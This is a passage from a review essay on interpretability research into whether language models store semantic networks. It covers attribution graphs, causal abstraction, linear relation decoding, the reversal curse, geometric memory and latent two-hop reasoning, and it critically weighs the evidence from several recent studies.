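An attribution graph can suggest a route that nobody had thought to look for, but it describes a modified copy of the model. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) warns that current estimates of the contributions can be noisy or incomplete, so a graph may lack real arrows or contain false ones. Labels on features can also mislead. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with formal languages in which sparse features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.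 An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a detailed hypothesis, which still has to be tested by changing the "Texas" or "bird" feature in the original model and observing the effect.

### When the mapping does the work

A high score on interchange interventions does not prove that the model runs the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the mapping between the model and the algorithm can produce the score instead.

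The mapping is a reversible function φ. It converts an activation into a new set of variables, the researcher replaces one of them, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. In distributed alignment search φ is a rotation, which is a linear function. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm then fits any neural network perfectly, under five assumptions:

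1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and ordered in such a way, that each step of the algorithm can have its own group of neurons.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If an activation identifies its input exactly, φ can in effect recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The algorithm is then in φ, and the network only supplies a record of the input and a way to produce outputs.

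Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one can learn such mappings in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tried to fit this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. When φ was a neural network, it could align the algorithm with models of every size, and it reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

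A linear φ, by contrast, came close to a perfect fit on the largest model only after that model had been trained, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify that intuition. They also note that the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

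Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem revives an old problem. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, under a loose enough mapping, ordinary physical objects would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is very contrived, because the mapping lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such mapping explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens in cases that weren't used to build it.

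Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes match each other the same way the faces do. Suppose we explain the child's success by saying that they compare the shapes, compare the faces, and compare the two results. The child should then also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

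When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping φ on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. In the canary example, a researcher could fit the mapping on canaries, robins and salmon, then test it on ostriches and herring.

Requiring φ to be linear is a more direct solution, but it assumes that models store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of this kind non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence of non-linear storage in neural networks more generally.

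A linear mapping can also find features that the model does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked in Pythia-1b for a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine one takes a plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They used a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Swapping the gender changed the verb as the rule predicts. This happened because the mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Moving the activation along the combined direction to swap the gender therefore also affected the verb.

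The same thing happened with a plausible rule, that Llama 3.1 8B keeps a variable for whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps made with the linear mapping had this effect. But removing the two dimensions the mapping had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model's addition hardly seems to depend on this supposed carry variable, although the researchers caution that models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

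Researchers disagree about what counts as an illusion here. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention is misleading if it relies on directions that normally have no influence on the output. Wu and colleagues answered that a real feature may overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues focus instead on whether the two directions are related in the model's ordinary processing.

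A parasite feature for the canary might combine a direction that distinguishes canaries from salmon with one that controls answers about wings. It therefore helps to ask the model many questions after one edit, since there is no particular reason to expect a mapping fitted only on wings to give the right answers about gills and feathers too.

### Graphs that analysts draw

Any computation can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each intermediate value and an arrow wherever one value depends on another. Even a pocket calculator has such a graph, so finding one in a language model is not in itself evidence of a semantic network.

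Dai and colleagues combine attribution graphs from all the steps of a model's written reasoning, then combine the results across many questions. Each node in the combined graph is a token at a particular layer, such as "the" at layer 20. In the models they studied, the most prominent nodes included the space, the full stop and "the". These nodes affect the output. When the researchers switched off "the" at layer 20 while a Qwen3 model was answering a question about the lungs, the model drifted from English into Chinese. Switching off the full stop at layer 25 changed the model's working in a sum about crayons and corrected its answer from 19 to 17.

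This is useful evidence about how information moves through the model. But a full stop at layer 25 is not a concept in the way "bird" is, and an arrow between two tokens represents how much one contributes to the other, not how the things those tokens name are related.

The Causal Concept Graphs of Meherab and colleagues look more like a semantic network because their nodes are sparse features. The team ran GPT-2 Medium on three sets of reasoning questions and averaged the activations at layer 12 over each prompt. They kept the 64 features that were active most often, and fitted an equation that predicts each feature from the others:

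C ≈ CW

Each row of *C* lists one prompt's feature values. A large enough weight W_ij becomes an arrow from feature *i* to feature *j*, and a penalty discourages loops. The finished graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

An arrow between two features in such a graph shows that the value of one helps to predict the value of the other across prompts, as "canary" might help to predict "cage". It can't show that the model first computed one and then used it to compute the other, because all the features in the graph come from the same averaged activation at the same layer.

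Meherab and colleagues support the causal reading with a score that compares the effect of switching off well-connected features with that of switching off random ones. Their graphs scored 5.65 on average, against 1.03 for a random choice. But they calculate the effect from the fitted equation, without running GPT-2 again. Setting feature *i* to zero changes the prediction for feature *j* by the value of *i* times W_ij. Features with many outgoing arrows therefore tend to score well, and random features often have no outgoing arrows, as Meherab and colleagues acknowledge. The score thus reflects the graph more than GPT-2. A stronger test would remove a feature from the activation at layer 12, run the rest of the model, and measure the features in later layers.

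### Nodes without English names

The canary network takes its nodes from ordinary English, which Pierucci and colleagues warn may be the wrong vocabulary for a language model. Probes need labels, and difference-in-means directions need two groups that a person has already separated, so these methods mostly find concepts that people already have. Even sparse features usually count as a success only when somebody can name them.

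Pierucci and colleagues use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is that if *N* is the number of states a network can be in at some point, there are 2^N ways to divide those states into two groups, and people could never describe more than a tiny fraction of them. This is true, but it is equally true of any system with enough states, such as a thermostat that measures temperature to many decimal places. They accept that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in the model's computation. They say it is an open empirical question whether models use distinctions that people can't express.

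Their warning still matters for interpreting weak results. A model might have no single feature for "bird" and instead sort animals by two properties that English has no words for, which together pick out canaries and robins well but ostriches poorly. A probe for "bird" would probably still find a direction that worked most of the time, and edits along it would change some of the expected answers but not others. A researcher could easily mistake this for the patchwork of rules that the heuristics account describes.

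Pierucci and colleagues suggest separating the study of an internal structure from its interpretation. A researcher can locate a structure, show that it recurs, and measure what happens when it changes without saying what it means. On that view, a model could have a network of relations whose nodes nobody can name, and the relational account of that model would still be correct.

### What would count as enough

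A network on paper matches a pattern in the activations when the two are isomorphic, meaning that the relations among the parts of one correspond to the relations among the parts of the other. Such matches are easy to find because any collection with enough members can be arranged into any structure, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires an exploitable isomorphism, meaning that the internal relations match relations that matter for the task and that later processing responds to those internal relations. Suppose the jars on a shop's shelf stand in order of price, with the cheapest on the left. The shopkeeper exploits the order if he finds a cheaper jar by reaching further left, but not if he reads each price from a label. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large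 Language Models?* (2025) examines whether matches of this kind could make a model's internal states refer to things in the world, which the claim about semantic networks doesn't require.

Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The last condition suggests a test that doesn't require editing the model's internal states. If a model misclassifies a bat as a bird, its "bird" state should be active, and the model should be more likely to generate claims that bats have feathers and lay eggs.

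In *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg also require that the structure not be a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. If a probe could find "bird" just as well in the raw input, finding it in the model's activations would not meet this requirement.

Together with the experiments on flexible mappings, these ideas give a demanding but workable standard for a claimed link such as "canary is a bird":

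1. A simple method, chosen in advance, finds the states for "canary" and "bird". The same method does much worse on random labels and on an untrained copy of the model.
2. Changing "bird" changes the answers that depend on it, each in the predicted direction, and leaves the others alone.
3. The same edit works for animals, wordings and questions that the researcher did not use to find it.
4. Removing the state damages the model's normal answers about birds more than removing something random of the same size.
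5. When the model makes a mistake about an animal's category by itself, its other answers about that animal are wrong in matching ways.

To show that the model follows links in sequence, researchers also need to make an edit that breaks the chain at one point, such as putting "tool" between "canary" and "breathes".

Few experiments meet every condition. A failure is also harder to interpret than a success. For instance, a search using rotations did not find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model adds almost perfectly. The model may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate, or it may add by a method that has no carry. Likewise, a failed search for "bird" would be evidence against only one proposed network, in one form and at one place in the model. The model might still contain a different network.

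## Are relations between concepts stored in the model's weights?

A quick way to build a semantic network from a language model is to ask it for word associations. Psychologists have long done this with people, giving them a cue such as "canary" and recording the words that come to mind. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave about 12,000 cues from a human study to three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku. They then built networks from the human and model responses so that researchers can compare the networks for biases such as gender stereotypes.

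These networks describe what the models output, but don't show that a network inside the model produced it. A program that only counts which words appear near each other in a large body of text might respond to "canary" with "cage", "yellow" and "mine". Researchers could repeat this for every cue and draw a graph with thousands of links, although the program has no representation of a canary living in a cage or being yellow. The graph also depends on how the researchers sample the responses. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) examines model associations at different settings of temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Changing the temperature can change the responses, and therefore the graph, without changing the model's weights.

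To find out whether the weights hold relations, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between question and answer.

### How a model recalls one fact

A model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" should continue with "Seattle". It has to combine the subject (the Space Needle) with the relation (being in a city), and the answer has to reach the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this process in GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

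The first experiment stopped the last position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, at earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the decisive information about the subject later.

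Meanwhile, the activation at the subject's last token changes from layer to layer. Geva and colleagues converted this activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer. They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

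This process, called enrichment, depends mostly on the model's early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. A token's activation can draw only on text up to that point, so when a prompt begins with the subject, enrichment cannot depend on the relation that follows. The model adds many facts about the Space Needle to the activation, whichever one is needed to complete the prompt.

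Attention then extracts the fact needed to complete the prompt. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position that already had the model's final answer as its top token. In the subject's activation, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention selected it from many candidates. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers a subject activation from an early layer, up to half of the extractions disappeared.

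Attention weights can also store part of the fact. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, and at least one head's weights linked the subject's tokens directly to the answer in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-style models, whereas models based on Qwen store factual associations more in attention.

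A process like this could support a semantic network, since an enriched subject resembles a node with its properties attached. But it could also consist of thousands of unrelated associations, one for each subject-answer pair. If the model instead has a link for "is in the city of", the same operation should map the Space Needle to Seattle and the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

### One formula for many subjects

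Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such an operation. They asked whether one linear formula could stand in for everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here *s* is the activation at the subject's last token in some earlier layer, and *o* is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* depend on the relation but not on the subject. The idea goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton's work on family trees.

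The researchers calculated *W* from eight example facts, without training a classifier as they would for a probe. For each fact, they worked out how much each number in *o* would change if each number in *s* changed slightly. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian, and *W* is the average of the eight Jacobians. The constant β, set once for each model, corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the changes.

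They collected 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, such as the instruments people play and the colours of fruit, and kept only the facts the model got right. They applied each formula to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is how often its top token matched the model's. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched GPT-J on most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer, so the formula relies on enrichment.

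Linear methods worked poorly on other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reached 6% faithfulness on that relation. The results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

They also ran the formula backwards to test whether the model uses what it describes. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and the same sentence about Cat Stevens with "guitar". The inverse of *W* gives the change to Davis's activation that should make the answer "guitar":

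s′ = s + W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

For the relations the paper compares in detail, this edit changed the answer about as often as replacing the whole activation with the other musician's. This is much better evidence of a link than a probe could give. But the score only measures whether the first token of the new answer ranked highest. It doesn't measure whether the model still gives the same birthplace and other properties for Davis, as it should if the edit affects only his instrument.

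In another experiment, the researchers misled GPT-J by repeating a falsehood in the prompt. For example, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence a third time and let the model finish it. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's formula to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. The stored fact was often still available while the model repeated the falsehood, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest text-transformation account.

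### Relations or general properties?

A linear decoder that works for one relation may also work for others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted a decoder for each relation and tested it on the subjects of all the other relations. They used GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and added relations that overlapped in meaning, for a total of 79.

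Many decoders were interchangeable. Three of the relations link an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic to the gender associated with it. Each of the three decoders reached a faithfulness of around 0.65 on all three sets of subjects. Swapping the decoders for a fruit's inside colour and its outside colour also did not change performance. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders mostly extract broad properties such as "gender" or "country", and don't represent specific relations.

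This matters because the second part of the claim about semantic networks requires each link to have a type. Suppose a person was born in Poland and became a citizen of France. Someone using a semantic network can follow "born in" to one country and "citizen of" to the other. A decoder that extracts whichever country is most strongly associated with the person would give the same answer for both relations. Subjects with two different answers would be a better test than subjects for whom a general property is enough. Most decoders for the original 47 relations still worked best on their own relation, so the overlap does not make every link illusory.

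Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give a reason some relations fit a formula much better than others. In OLMo-3-7B, the formula for a country's capital matched the model 87.5% of the time, and the one for a person's father only 7.5%. They built a readout, which they call an entity lens, from the prompt "X is known for", using other subjects of the same type. It contains no information about capitals or fathers. They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question about a particular relation.

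Across 28 relations, this ranking predicted the formulas' faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. A relation seems easy to decode linearly when its answer is already prominent in what the model associates with the subject. When the model wrote freely about the subjects, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11%. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Merullo and colleagues that the formulas work better when subject and answer often occur together in the training text, a result that a theory of pure word association would predict too.

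The scoring is also flawed, because researchers usually compare only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the set on universities, OLMo's first token was "University", which a formula can match without identifying which university the person attended. The share of relations that fit a linear formula is therefore a rough figure.

Different methods also give different results. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear map for each relation on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. It scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films, far above chance. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extended the linear analysis to every layer and, according to Rohweder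 and colleagues, found that the fit varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. This dependence on wording makes the link different from the single labelled arrow in the canary network.

### Synonyms, opposites and kinds

The "is a" link from canary to bird connects two general concepts, unlike links between a landmark and a city. Linguists call it hypernymy when it leads to the more general term and hyponymy when it leads to the more specific one. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested for both, along with synonymy and antonymy, in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and Llama 3.1 8B.

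One experiment used 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, a hand-built semantic network of English, and 1,000 unrelated pairs for comparison. Each pair went into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". A linear probe then predicted which of five labels fit the pair from the model's activations, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs.

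The probes did better on larger models. The table's accuracy columns give the result at each model's best layer. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers changed the sparse features in Llama that the probe relied on most for each relation. "Added" is the net share of unrelated pairs that the probe switched to the relation when the researchers inserted those features. "Removed" is the share of genuine pairs that the probe stopped assigning to the relation when the researchers set the features to zero.

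| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama: added | Llama: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy (happy, joyful) | 49% | 54% | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy (happy, sad) | 68% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernymy (dog, animal) | 54% | 56% | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy (dog, beagle) | 58% | 64% | 84% | 75% | 41% |
| No relation (dog, table) | 55% | 68% | 93% | – | – |

The result for antonyms is especially useful because words like "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts. If the models recorded only how similar two words are, antonyms should look like synonyms. In the middle layers, all the groups of words did look nearly identical by the usual measure of similarity. But the probe separated antonyms from the other pairs almost perfectly in Llama, so the activations contain information about the type of relation that similarity doesn't capture.

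The evidence that the models encode a relation's direction was weaker. In a separate test with the two hierarchical relations and unrelated pairs, Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words and swapped the labels to match. Llama's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on hypernym pairs but from 89% to 65% on hyponym pairs, and the smaller models showed the same imbalance. Diera and Scherp suggest that the models encode hypernymy redundantly across many features, which would also explain why removing some of those features had less effect than expected from the results of adding them. But the two relations used different word pairs, so part of the gap may come from the words themselves. A probe could also do fairly well by detecting that "animal" is a general word and "beagle" a specific one, without detecting any link between the two concepts.

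The interventions provide only limited evidence. Diera and Scherp changed the features that the probe weighted most heavily, then measured the effect on the same probe. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the choice of features mattered, but in the two smaller models even the chosen features had much less influence. Diera and Scherp did not measure the effect on Llama's output, and they say explicitly that they make no claim about the model's own predictions. By Woods's standard, the features are only candidates for links until a later computation in the model is shown to use them.

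### Reading a fact backwards

In those experiments, the prompt contained both words. Retrieving one entity from the other is harder, especially in the direction that the training text never used. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described this kind of failure and called it the reversal curse. A model that learns from its training text that Alice's husband is Bob often can't name Bob's wife.

The test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is not always enough. "A canary is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a canary, so the question has to use the correct inverse relation, such as "wife of" for "husband of".

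The process that Geva and colleagues found would explain the failure. If training on the sentence about Alice makes the early layers add "Bob" to Alice's activation, nothing in that process makes them add "Alice" to Bob's. The model would have stored the fact only as a property of Alice, whereas a reader can follow a link in a drawing of the network in either direction.

The reversal curse persists in models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on facts stated in one direction, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. When they changed the recipe for the training data, it answered 50% correctly. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with this recipe,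 which contradicts earlier suggestions that the curse is a fundamental limit of such models.

Other fixes change the training task. Models can learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence instead of only predicting the next word, so they sometimes have to predict "Alice" from "Bob". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods of this kind on four sets of reversal questions. The methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Probes and measurements of the models' internals found little sign of a single representation of each fact that works in both directions. They suggest that the models store "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as separate entries.

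Correct answers in both directions are weak evidence that a model stores one shared link, because a large model's training text may describe a famous couple both ways. Facts the model has learned in only one direction, such as those about invented people, make a better test.

### A lookup table or a map?

A model could store each fact as a separate entry in its weights, like a lookup table. Researchers call this associative memory. Alternatively, learning many facts together could arrange the concepts into a larger structure. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial graphs, so their results may not hold for large models trained on ordinary text.

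Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node *u*, and f(u)[v] the score that the model gives to *v* as the next token after *u*. In the simplest associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),  W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ over all stored pairs (a, b)

The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, so the score is high only for pairs that the model has stored. A memory with links from canary to bird and from bird to animal would give "canary" and "animal" a score near zero. In the simplest geometric memory, the matrix disappears and the embeddings do the work:

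f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here the embeddings of connected nodes move close together, so "canary" ends up fairly near "animal" even if the two never appeared together in training.

To find out which kind of memory models form, the researchers used a graph with a central node and many separate paths of equal length leading out from it. The models learned every link in both directions. On the large graphs, they needed both directions to avoid the reversal curse. The researchers also trained them, on some of the paths, to produce the whole route from the centre when given the node at the far end.

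The first step of the route is the hardest, because the model has to work out which path leads to the given end. If it stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back link by link. Without feedback on the steps in between, the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Yet the models learned to find the first step for paths of 6 to 10 links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained some models on the links and on only the first step of 75% of the paths, then tested them on the first step of the rest. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, and accuracy reached 100% on some of them.

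The embeddings of a path's two ends lay closer to each other than to those of other paths' ends, so the model could pick the right first step by choosing the nearest candidate. When the researchers fixed the embeddings in advance, which forces the model to use a lookup table, it failed at this task.

It is unclear why models arrange their memory geometrically. Training on path-finding can't be the whole reason, because models that had learned only the individual links developed the same arrangement. Limited capacity doesn't explain it either, since the same architectures could store small graphs as a lookup table when their embeddings were fixed. A lookup table is also easier to learn. On one tiny graph, it took 2 training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. The geometric arrangement also saves little space on sparse graphs like these, where a lookup table is at most about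 twice as complex.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simpler two-layer model. A graph can be represented as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked. Multiplying A by itself ℓ times counts the routes of ℓ steps between nodes. As ℓ grows, a few directions, the top eigenvectors of A, dominate the result. Training the two-layer model on single links pushes its embeddings towards almost the same directions, so they pick up information about distant nodes that no training example contained. Transformers form a less tidy version of this structure, possibly because they mix it with associative memory.

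This structure goes beyond the pairs in the training data, but it is only partly a semantic network. The graphs had one kind of link, and the geometry, like spreading activation, records how near two nodes are but not how they are related. The researchers note that geometric retrieval is approximate and may produce false associations, and that the associative view is enough for unrelated facts.

Geometric memory also makes correct answers harder to interpret. A model that finds the right path from a node ten links away may have reached the answer in one step by comparing distances, rather than by following each link.

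## Does a model follow the links in sequence when a question needs several facts?

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model needs one stored fact. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it needs two, unless it has stored the answer whole. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. This is a two-hop question, and Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is its bridge entity. If r₁ stands for "the state containing" and r₂ for "the capital of", then

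r₁(Dallas) = Texas,  r₂(Texas) = Austin,  r₂(r₁(Dallas)) = Austin

Researchers test for latent reasoning by making the model answer immediately. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" can read Texas back from its own text, which splits one two-hop question into two simple ones. When it answers immediately, it has to find Texas and use it in a single pass through its layers. A two-hop question answered this way therefore directly tests the third part of the claim about semantic networks, that each step supplies what the next one needs.

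Which layer stores each fact also matters, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a single pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example of a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Suppose a model stores the performer of the song in its 20th layer and the name of John Lennon's wife only in its 10th. It would identify Lennon too late to look up Yoko Ono, so it could know both facts and still fail to answer the question.

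A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the bridge, either. Its training documents may often mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, or the model may have guessed a likely name. To address this, researchers can look for the bridge entity inside the model and change it, or choose questions that are hard to answer from such associations or by guessing.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin".

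The researchers began with an attribution graph, built from a modified copy of the model called the replacement model. This copy had 30 million sparse features, and the researchers grouped related ones by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate the "say a capital" features, which favour naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features together raise the probability of "Austin".

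The graph also has an arrow that runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. One would expect such a shortcut in a model trained on many texts that mention both cities. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning here, so more than one of the rival accounts can be true of a single answer.

The researchers tested this graph in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model's completions were not capitals. The state and the relation therefore seem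 to contribute separately to the answer.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the intermediate fact, Texas, with California. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with other places, and the swap required a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state.

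This is the altered-step test with Texas in place of "bird". The answer changed to match the new bridge, which the simplest text-transformation account doesn't explain. The suppression results showed that the answer also depended on the features for "capital", which makes it less likely that California features favour the word "Sacramento" whatever the question is. A further check would be to make the same swap in questions about the state's largest city or its governor, where "Sacramento" would be wrong.

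The case shows that this mechanism exists but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The replacement model also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why information moved from one word to another. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer. The researchers consider the best validation to be the effects on the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

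### Earlier searches for the bridge

Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each of the two component questions. They found a large gap in several models. Balesni and colleagues describe a later paper by Sohee Yang and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), as inconclusive because performance varied so much between subject areas.

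According to Balesni and colleagues, Eden Biran and colleagues found in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that models often identified the bridge entity correctly but failed to use it in later layers. When Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models did better on multi-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, list this among the main evidence that models compute bridge entities first and final answers afterwards. The improvement also fits the title *Hopping Too Late*, because if a model identifies the bridge entity too late, moving it to an earlier layer could let the model look up the second fact.

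Nobody could be sure how often the first and last entities had appeared together in a model's training data, which weakened all of these studies.

### Questions that leave no shortcut

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without following the links. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson and the United States often appear together in text, so a model could skip the year. It could also choose the United States simply because it is a frequent answer to such questions.

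To exclude the first shortcut, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and kept only questions whose first and last entities never occurred in the same document. To exclude the second, they removed key information from each question, for instance by replacing Johansson's name with "the person", and dropped the question for any model that still answered correctly. They also discarded cases where a model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates.

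Their final dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 test cases. The score counts only questions for which the model knows both single facts:

latent composability = (both single facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both single facts right)

Across 41 models, the results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity.

| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
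| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall score is low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 cases, or about 96%, have a year as the bridge. Most of these ask for a Nobel laureate in a person's birth year. Only 166 cases have a country as the bridge, because entities linked through a country often appear in the same documents and the filter removed most of those cases. Neither the overall success rate of about 8% nor the rate of over 80% for country cases is a good summary, since the first mostly reflects the year cases and the second rests on at most 166 questions for each model.

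Yang and colleagues suggest that country questions may be so much easier because models learn facts about countries together, or in combination, more often during training. A simpler possible reason is that a university's country is already prominent in the activation at the university's name, so the first hop is almost done before the model gets to the second. Rohweder and colleagues found that when a model writes freely about a city, it nearly always mentions the country, and the same may be true of universities. A person's birth year is probably much less prominent. The country questions would then be easier but still genuine two-hop questions.

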